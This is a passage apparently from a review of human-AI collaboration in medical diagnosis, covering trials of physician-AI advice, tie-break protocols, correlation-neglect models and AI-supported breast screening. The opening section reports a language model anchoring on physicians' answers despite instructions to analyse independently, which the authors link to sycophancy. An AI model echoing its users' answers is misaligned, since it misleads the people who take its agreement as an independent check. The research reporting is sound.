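### When the AI anchors on the doctor

The facilitator of the sessions noticed that the AI's list of diagnoses in the human-first transcripts often looked like the physician's, even though the model had instructions in its system prompt to complete its "independent analysis" before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues then randomly sampled 58 cases, 29 from each order and matched by case. They counted how often the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that a human-first physician had given.

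| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses in the AI's list | 3% | 48% |
| Complete overlap in next steps | 24% | 52% |

The 3% rules out the explanation that the physicians' diagnoses were simply the obvious ones, because the AI would then have listed them without help. Everett and colleagues describe the effect as the AI anchoring on the physician, rather than the reverse, which is the more common worry. They connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training that rewards answers people like can encourage this tendency. Another, simpler reason is that a language model generates its answer from everything in its input, and an instruction to ignore part of the input does not remove that part.

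This damages the second opinion even if the AI remains accurate on average, because the physician takes agreement as confirmation. As in the calculation for the tie-break protocol, let H and A be the chances that the physician and the AI are right, with two possible answers and independent errors. Now let the AI merely repeat the physician's answer in a share c of cases. When the two agree, the answer is right with probability

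H[c + (1 − c)A] / (c + (1 − c)[HA + (1 − H)(1 − A)]).

With H = 0.75 and A = 0.9, an answer that the physician and the AI agree on has a 96% chance of being right if the AI never copies (c = 0). If the AI copies half the time, that chance falls to 84%, and the AI contradicts only 45% of the physician's errors instead of 90%. The value of c is illustrative, since overlap between the lists does not show how often the AI copied a final answer. Everett and colleagues scored the AI's unaided answers only in the AI-first order, so the trial does not show whether the physician's input made the AI's list worse.

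The remedy is to keep the physician's judgement out of the AI's input until the AI has answered. The software can send the case alone, store the reply, and then send both answers in a second request for a comparison. The evidence comes from an unplanned analysis of 58 cases with one model, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. But the effect was large and the fix requires only one extra request, so there is little reason to wait for a bigger study.

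Other parts of the protocol that depended on instructions also failed at times. The AI left out the synthesis in 10% of human-first cases. Six physicians sometimes departed from the procedure, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers or continuing in the previous case's chat. Software can enforce all of these steps.

### Trained physicians still follow wrong advice

The AI in that trial was usually right, so the trial reveals little about what physicians do when a model is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues made the model wrong on purpose, in a trial they first reported as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the protocol:

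1. Forty-four physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases.
2. They could consult a language model's suggestions if they wished. One group got the suggestions unaltered. The other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.
3. The physician made the final decision, and graders who did not know the groups scored the recorded answers.

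The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though every participant had taken the course. The result shows that a hospital cannot treat a course as sufficient protection against over-reliance. It cannot show how often trained physicians would be misled in ordinary use, because there were errors in half the cases. As Sánchez points out, the training may still have been useful, since untrained physicians might have done worse still. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only trained physicians.

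Sánchez suggests that written advice may be especially hard to resist because checking a diagnosis drawn from a long history takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, whereas a radiologist can check a flagged region by looking at it. This does not fit easily with the ECG experiments, where readers seemed to benefit from having a named diagnosis to check. The difference may be that an ECG reader has all the evidence on one sheet, but nobody has tested this.

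### Trials with newer models

Even with stronger models, physicians using AI still do worse than AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the model's suggestions and 37.2% without them, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The trial recorded few cases in which physicians changed a right first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The suggestions were in a frozen format, which presumably kept the model from adapting them to the physician.

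The last column below gives the physicians' gain as a share of the distance between their score without AI and the AI's own score.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, human-first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI-first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Nephrology trial, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

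The trials used different measures and comparison groups, so only large differences in that column are informative. The nephrology physicians without AI had no reference tools either, which makes the AI look better. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, likewise found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

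All of these cases arrived as written summaries, which someone had already reduced to the relevant facts. That probably favours a language model, since a working doctor has to find those facts by questioning and examining the patient. Trials of language-model alerts in live clinics avoid the problem. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, went part of the way by having 13 Spanish family doctors question simulated patients aloud:

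1. The doctor interviewed the patient, a voice system built on GPT-4o. In a random 140 of the 260 consultations, a diagnostic assistant listened in and displayed suggestions as the conversation went on.
2. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions in the background and the doctor never saw them.
3. The doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. The platform recorded these along with the assistant's suggestions, and three family doctors who did not know the condition judged both.

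Doctors included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The AI alone was not significantly better than unassisted doctors. That result would be expected if written summaries had inflated the AI's lead elsewhere, but the estimate is very imprecise because the trial had so few doctors. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its author affiliations.

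This trial is more informative about over-reliance than its size would suggest because it includes consultations in which the assistant's suggestions were hidden. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see it made the matching error in 19 of 47 (40%). Without that comparison, all 29 errors would have looked like over-reliance. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it remains uncertain how much seeing the wrong suggestion misled doctors. The trial does show that doctors and a language model often make the same mistake independently.

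## Separate judgements with a tie-break instead of advice

In the trials of doctors and language models, one doctor always had to decide whether the AI's advice was right. The tie-break protocol removes that task, because nobody receives advice:

1. One person and the AI judge the same case separately, and a shared answer stands.
2. If they differ, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.
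3. The organisation records every answer.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and three colleagues compared this protocol with using AI as an advisor, based on ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people.

| Task | People | Cases | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (two datasets) | 109 and 20 dermatologists | 196 and 24 | 80% and 83% |
| Colorectal lesions (two datasets) | 10 expert and 11 less expert endoscopists | 504 each | 79% |
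| Beer and book reviews, positive or negative (two datasets) | 92 and 91 lay people | 50 each | 84% |
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | 80 lay people | 319 | 87% |
| News headlines, true or false | 241 lay people | 40 | 52% |
| Videos, genuine or deepfake | 304 lay people | 54 | 78% |
| Offenders, rearrested or not | 271 lay people | 1,983 | 67% |

Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-break protocol; nobody worked under it. For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and calculated how often the protocol would have reached the right answer. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

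The tie-break was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. Datasets with many cases dominate the pooled figure, because the statistical model allowed datasets to differ in difficulty but not in how much the tie-break helped. About 80% of the cases concern rearrest or colorectal lesions, so the gain in all ten datasets is better evidence of a general benefit than the pooled figure.

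Four of the datasets also included people who saw an explanation with the advice, in 16 conditions. The tie-break was more accurate than advice with an explanation in 11 of these conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three less accurate results all came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. For the dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the tie-break raised it by 3 points. This is the only comparison with trained professionals, and the other 15 involve lay people reading online reviews.

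### Two formulas and a worked example

Let H and A again be the probabilities that a person working alone and the AI are right. Advice needs two more symbols. R is the probability that a person who is wrong adopts the AI's right answer, and W is the probability that a person who is right adopts the AI's wrong answer. If there are two possible answers, errors are independent, everyone is equally accurate and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then:

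Tie-break accuracy = HA + H(1 − A)H + (1 − H)AH

Advice accuracy = HA + H(1 − A)(1 − W) + (1 − H)AR

The tie-break formula is the one that explained the ECG result, with the disagreements split into cases where only the person is right (second term) and cases where only the AI is right (third term). The advice formula has the same structure. After a disagreement, a tie-break depends on the second person judging the case correctly, while advice depends on the first person responding correctly to being contradicted.

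Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, and people adopt 34% of correct contrary advice and 20% of wrong contrary advice. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 cases.

| First answers | Cases | Right after a tie-break | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the person right | 140 | 98 | 112 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 168 | 82 |
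| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 826 | 754 |

The tie-break reaches 82.6% accuracy and advice 75.4%. The second person judges 380 of the 1,000 cases, or about five extra judgements for each extra correct decision. If W stayed at 20%, advice would match the tie-break only if people adopted about 64% of correct contrary advice, nearly twice as much as they do.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the advantage comes from. The tie-break wins when

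(1 − H)A(H − R) > H(1 − A)(1 − W − H).

The left side is its gain when only the AI is right, and the right side is its loss when only the first person is right. In the example, the gain is 8.6 points and the loss is 1.4.

### Why a second person sides with the AI more often

In the ten datasets, when people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and abandoned it in the other 20%. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same answer in 71% of the cases where the AI was right.

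The second person simply answered the question and usually got it right, so this result does not mean that they were more open to AI. A person who receives contrary advice has the harder job of working out which of two answers is wrong when one of them is their own.

Berger and colleagues separate two possible weaknesses with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. One is a poor ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, written d′. The other is a general reluctance to accept advice, written c:

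d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½[z(R) + z(W)]

Here z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that people accept wrong advice as often as right advice, and a positive c means that they tend to reject advice, whether right or wrong. Adoption rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and also tend to reject both.

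Encouraging people to trust the AI more would change only c. In the worked example, even the best value of c would raise accuracy with advice to just over 80%, because people who can barely tell good advice from bad can do little better than copy the AI. To match the tie-break's 82.6%, they would also need about twice the ability to tell good advice from bad, which is a lot to expect from training or a better interface.

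The 34% is approximate because different people worked with and without advice in four of the datasets, so Berger and colleagues had to infer adoption from differences between the groups. Some groups accept far more. Campagner and colleagues report that the endoscopists in the colorectal study accepted 77% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 36% of the wrong advice. At those rates, advice would give 83.4% accuracy in the example, slightly above the tie-break. The tie-break was still more accurate on the colorectal data, probably because the endoscopists were about as accurate as the AI and so made good tie-breakers.

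### The price when the AI is wrong

When the AI was wrong, the tie-break was about 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, while people who received wrong advice kept their own right answer in 80% of cases.

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, a second person would be equally likely to be right whether or not the AI was. But a lesion that the software classifies as harmless often looks harmless to a doctor too. Replacing the tie-breaker's 70% in the example with the observed 71% and 47% lowers the protocol's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6%. Its lead over advice shrinks from seven points to four, close to the pooled result, and it is then slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

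The tie-break scored about 10 points higher than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points lower when it was wrong. It therefore does better overall if the AI is right more than 53% of the time, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a hospital may care far more about missed tumours than false alarms. The tie-break also did well at avoiding missed cases, detecting more of the true positives, such as cancers and deepfakes, than advice did in all ten datasets. It cleared more of the true negatives in only half of them.

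Designers also cannot count on people to resist wrong advice 80% of the time. Participants in the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues resisted it far less often, perhaps because they did not have to commit to an answer first.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People also easily miss how advice is affected by overlap between what they know and what an AI knows. Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's 30 November 2026 announcement of new work on the subject, gives the example of a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as proof that it is right. If both relied on the same misleading shadow, the AI's agreement is no further evidence for the diagnosis.

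The work itself is a mathematical model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, every case has a pool of cues, such as features of a scan. The person has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI has)

Each side adds up its cues to get the log-odds of a "yes", written ℓ_H for the person and ℓ_A for the AI. A person who ignores the overlap completely answers "yes" when

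ℓ_H + βℓ_A > 0,

where β is trust and equals 1 when she gives the AI's evidence full weight. Any cue they share enters this sum twice. A person who understood the overlap would reduce the weights to compensate. If she and the AI were equally capable, for instance, she would multiply both by 1/(1 + λ).

A side's capability, τ, is its number of cues times the informativeness of each cue. Working alone, that side is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a person who ignores the overlap, two thresholds then determine who should decide. Advice makes her less accurate than she is alone if

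τ_A < τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β,

and the AI alone is more accurate than the person with advice if

τ_A > τ_H[2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)]/(4βλ).

The table applies these thresholds to a person who is right 70% of the time alone and gives the AI full weight.

| Overlap | AI accuracy at which advice harms | AI accuracy at which the person with advice is best |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | up to 90% |
| 50% | none | up to 75% |
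| 90% | below 68% | 68% to 71% |

When a person and an AI rely on mostly the same cues, hardly any AI is worth using as an adviser. A weak AI leads the person to count more of the shared evidence twice, and a strong AI would be more accurate deciding alone. Improving a weak AI can even make the person less accurate, because the cues it gains are mostly ones the person already has.

A larger model will not necessarily reduce the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same group, describes overlap as roughly constant when an AI collects more cues from a fixed pool. If a doctor already has 60% of the relevant cues, about 60% of those the AI picks up at random will be ones she already has. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to supply what people miss, even if that does not make the AI more accurate.

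When a person trusts an AI less, a weak, redundant AI does her less harm, because she gives less weight to the information she counts twice. But she also loses some of the benefit of a strong AI's advice. Full trust is therefore not always the right goal, and a designer needs to know how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's before encouraging people to rely on the AI more.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a 2025 dataset of people answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The protocol was human-first:

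1. The participant answered alone and stated a level of confidence.
2. The participant saw the AI's response and gave a final answer, which settled any disagreement.
3. The dataset's creators recorded both answers, the confidence and the AI's response.

Across the 2,199 analysed pairs of answers from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People working with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% of GPT-4o alone. People working with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's 78.7%.

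These results are more informative about under-reliance than about correlation neglect. People gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but could not show how much of it people noticed. The experiment therefore could not properly test the model's prediction that double counting causes harm.

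Another result from Kong and colleagues favours advice. They simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule did 2.6 points better than people working with GPT-4o, but 1.4 points worse than people working with Llama. People probably beat the rule with Llama because they could read its reasoning and notice when it was bad, which a tie-breaker who never sees the AI's answer cannot do.

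### Giving the confident cases to the AI

Professional radiologists make both mistakes, according to Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the latest version of a paper first circulated in 2023. Their experiment with 227 radiologists worked as follows:

1. Radiologists read chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, given as probabilities, and contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.
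2. The radiologist made the assessment and so settled any disagreement with the AI.
3. The researchers recorded the probabilities that radiologists gave, with and without AI, and compared them with the judgement of an expert panel.

The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although contextual information did. Yet the AI was accurate enough to have helped. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, reported in a talk that it ranked cases by risk better than 78% of the radiologists and gave more accurate probabilities than 90% of them (summarised in Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its predictions as independent of their own information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment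 with qualitative rather than numerical advice, also found that people gave AI too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. In Rajpurkar's version, the AI reads the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. Errors fell by 10 percentage points where the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, but uncertain AI advice did harm.

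Allocation by confidence could save much of the human labour. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of all cases. It is confident on half of them and right on 95% of that half, so it is right on 65% of the rest. If people judge the rest instead and are right on 70%, overall accuracy is 82.5%. The tie-break in the worked example achieved almost the same accuracy, but it used 1.38 human judgements per case instead of 0.5.

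But the AI's difficult cases may well be difficult for people too. If people are right on only 60% of them, accuracy falls to 77.5%, which is lower than if the AI had decided every case. Overlapping errors therefore weaken allocation by confidence as well as the tie-break. Allocation by confidence also means that no person checks the AI's confident errors, which make up 25 of every 1,000 cases in the example. Under a tie-break, two people who disagree with the AI can overrule it however confident it is.

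The choice depends partly on what people know that the AI does not. A radiologist who knows from the patient's history that a shadow is an old scar can correct a confident AI, but only if she sees the case. If such information often changes the answer, the AI's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases people don't need to review. Allocation makes better use of scarce radiologists when the AI has all the relevant information and its stated confidence has proved reliable on local cases.

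Perhaps neither remedy suits every radiologist or stays suitable for long. Ramesh and colleagues also report a follow-up with 140 radiologists in which experience, specialty and previous use of AI did not predict who benefited from assistance. Radiologists' habits may also change once they use the AI daily. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of an AI used in live clinical work to detect blood clots in the lungs, reports that disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. Its data cannot show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had stopped checking it.

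### Extra labour, lay judges and stronger AI

The tie-break needs more human judgements than advice but fewer than double reading. Across the ten datasets, the second person would have judged between 22% of cases (book reviews) and 49% (hotel reviews). In the worked example, two people who judge every case, with a third to settle disagreements, would be right in 78.4% of cases and use 2.42 human judgements per case. The tie-break with AI would be right in 82.6% and use 1.38. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites a live trial in UK breast screening in which AI replaced the second reader. Performance was equivalent, and human reading fell by 46%.

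An organisation can limit the staff time needed by using its best people only to settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues divided participants in five of the datasets into thirds by their unaided accuracy. Compared with receiving advice, a person from the bottom third gained 17 points when someone from the top third broke the ties, while a person from the top third lost about 3 points when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third. The 17 points are probably too high, because the researchers ranked people on the same answers they used in the simulation. The dermatologists in one dataset judged only about 14 different lesions each, so some of the top third were merely lucky, and the same lucky answers were used again when they broke ties. Even so, having senior staff break ties is sensible and costs nothing extra to arrange.

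Lay people made up 88% of the participants and produced 70% of the decisions. This matters less because the tie-break also won in all four datasets with doctors, and accurate people make better tie-breakers. However, the doctors' data lack realism, because the doctors judged isolated images or video clips, with no patient present and no colleague waiting for an answer.

Stronger AI is a more serious problem. None of the systems in the ten datasets, which include a simple text classifier for the hotel reviews and ChatGPT 3.5 for the headlines, was right more than 87% of the time. As the ECG calculation showed, a tie-break between weak readers cannot improve on a much stronger AI. If people are right 70% of the time, the tie-break improves on the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below about 84%, even if errors are independent. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the protocol in the worked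 example would be right 86.8% of the time and would cost more than using the AI alone.

When the AI is strong, advice can do better than a tie-break. In ChatBench, people followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements and were right 85.1% of the time. The tie-break formula gives about 79% for people who are right 61% of the time and an AI that is right 88.4% of the time. The formula is a rough fit for questions with more than two options, but the six-point gap is large enough to suggest that weak tie-breakers would have thrown away much of what GPT-4o got right. The hotel reviews showed the same problem with an older system, since a tie-breaker who is right half the time does no better than a coin toss.

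Live use would also raise practical questions that a simulation avoids. For the colorectal lesions, Berger and colleagues counted every "uncertain" diagnosis as wrong, whether it came from a person or the AI. A real protocol would need a rule for these cases, and the obvious one is to send them to the second person. The second person would also know that every case was disputed, and might work harder or start guessing what the AI had said. Mixing in a random sample of cases on which the first person and the AI agreed would prevent this, and would also reveal some of their shared errors, which the protocol otherwise never detects.

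The evidence moderately supports using a tie-break instead of advice where people are about as accurate as the AI and often reject its correct advice. It does not support the protocol where the AI is much more accurate than the available tie-breakers. A hospital testing the protocol on independent answers to local cases should check how often the second reader is right when the first reader and the AI disagree. It should calculate this separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because an overall average would hide the shared errors.

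## Breast screening: AI sorts the images and radiologists decide

Breast screening programmes combined separate human judgements long before they had AI. Most European programmes use double reading of mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast:

1. Two radiologists each judge the examination normal or suspicious. In some hospitals neither sees the other's answer, and in others the second reader does.
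2. If both judge it normal, the woman receives a negative result.
3. If either has doubts, the case usually goes to a discussion between radiologists, who decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.
4. The programme records the readings, the recall decision and any cancer that a biopsy confirms.

Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened has breast cancer, so nearly all the images radiologists read are from women without the disease. Many countries have too few radiologists to read them.

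### Sorting by risk score in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested triage by AI as a way of saving some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to a new protocol, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, set out:

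1. An AI system called Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale puts about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marks suspicious spots, but these marks stay hidden until the radiologist turns them on at the end of the reading.
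4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, or refers a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The researchers recorded the readings, meetings, recalls and cancers. They do not report how often the marks changed a radiologist's mind.

This protocol is AI-first for the score, which radiologists see before they judge the images, and human-first for the marks, which they see afterwards. The researchers showed the score early because they wanted radiologists to anchor on it, creating what they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low scores should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who knows that it is more common among high scores should look harder.

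If 90% of 100,000 examinations go to one reader and 10% go to two, radiologists make 110,000 readings instead of 200,000, a cut of 45%. The trial reported a cut of 44.2%, from 109,692 readings to 61,248. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, which by itself would have cut readings by about 46%. But the totals seem to count each consensus meeting as two more readings, and meetings were as common with AI as without it, which would make the overall cut smaller.

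With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 women (5.0 per 1,000) without it. The ratio of the two rates is 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). False alarms hardly changed, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue.

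The advantage seems to have grown during the trial. Sánchez notes that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite significant. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the remaining women, a much wider gap. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. That is plausible, but with so few cancers the change could also be due to chance.

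### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous, there should be fewer interval cancers.

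Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The interval cancer rate was the trial's main outcome, and the researchers designed the trial to test it for non-inferiority. Such a test is meant to rule out that a new protocol is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. It suits a protocol that saves labour, because even equal results would be a good reason to adopt it.

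The margin was 20%, so the ratio of the two rates had to be reliably below 1.20:

ratio = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI protocol was non-inferior. Only an upper end below 1.00 would have shown a reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as a finding. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), correctly calls it nonsignificant.

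The margin is also a value judgement. Twenty percent of 1.76 is about 0.35 per 1,000 women, so the researchers would have called the protocol non-inferior even if they could not rule out about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. People may reasonably disagree about whether almost halving the readings justifies that risk.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose significantly from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening and would appear even if many of those cancers were harmless. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. The AI group also had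 fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, such as tumours over 2 cm (38 compared with 48), but the researchers present these counts only as description.

The trial tested the sorting, the visible score and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Sorting probably explains the saved labour but not the extra cancers found, because every woman in the standard group already had two readers and sorting only reduces that number. The extra detections more likely came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at images with high scores. A third group with sorting but no marks would have helped to settle this.

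MASAI strongly supports the protocol as a whole as a substitute for double reading in programmes like Sweden's. The evidence is weaker for other programmes because the trial used 16 radiologists, one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, in a region that recalls few women. The trial does not support leaving examinations to the AI alone. One of the researchers stressed in The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* that at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

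### An AI reader that radiologists cannot see

A programme can instead treat the AI as one more independent reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, did this with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, in a study called ScreenTrustCAD:

1. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the examination. The radiologists saw neither the AI's result nor each other's.
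2. If any of the three judged it abnormal, the case went to a discussion between two radiologists.
3. Those two saw the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.
4. The hospital's system recorded all three readings, so the researchers could work out what any combination of readers would have found.

Two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the AI 261, the AI alone 246, and all three readers 269. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The researchers had set the limit for non-inferiority at 15% fewer cancers, and the result was well within it.

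Because the study compared the combinations on the same women, differences between groups can't affect the results. But the hospital always used all three readers, so no radiologist read images knowing that the only other reader was an AI. "AI alone" is a little misleading, because two radiologists still made every recall decision. The study counted only cancers found within three months of screening, so it did not measure interval cancers. It gives moderate support for replacing one of two readers with AI, as long as radiologists still discuss the suspicious cases.

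Hiding the AI's result protects the first reading from anchoring, but radiologists can still give the AI's flags too little weight in the discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower and colleagues found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the image than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the radiologists may have wanted stronger evidence before acting on them, in which case they may have dismissed some real cancers.

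A British study gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took 45,602 past examinations from two London centres and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. More than three years of follow-up showed which women later developed cancer.

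| Share of interval cancers flagged | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| After arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |

The AI more than doubled the number of these cancers flagged before arbitration, but most of the gain was lost at arbitration. In all, the pairs overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Some of these decisions were reasonable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the tumour's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The overall result was still non-inferior to two human readers.

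The AI halved the number of ordinary readings, but 53% more cases needed arbitration, so reading time fell by only an estimated 40%. A programme that adds a hidden AI reader should record the AI flags that its radiologists overrule and check later which of those women developed cancer.

Adding the AI as a third reader, without removing anyone, finds more cancers but doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this with 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. An AI score of 10 was enough to send a case to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's result. The three readers together found 115 cancers, compared with 105 for the two radiologists. The meeting had to consider 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and recalled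 838 women instead of 689. For each extra cancer found, there were about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. All nine of the extra invasive cancers were of a type that usually has a good prognosis, so the benefit looks rather small for that many extra discussions and recalls.

### Normal tags and late warnings in Germany

PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, tested a protocol that uses the AI only where it is confident. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe how it worked:

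1. Two radiologists read each examination independently. Each chose, for every examination, whether to use viewing software with AI.
2. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist, before anyone read them. This applied to 57% of examinations.
3. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software stayed silent at first. If the radiologist judged such an examination normal, a warning appeared with the location of the suspicious area, and she could accept or reject it.
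4. If either radiologist still found the examination suspicious, a consensus conference decided on recall.
5. The software recorded each tag, each warning and whether the radiologist accepted it.

The warning works like the alert on disagreement in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, and the tag is a form of AI-first. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose warnings were accepted turned out to have cancer. These were 12% of the cancers in the AI group. The other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.

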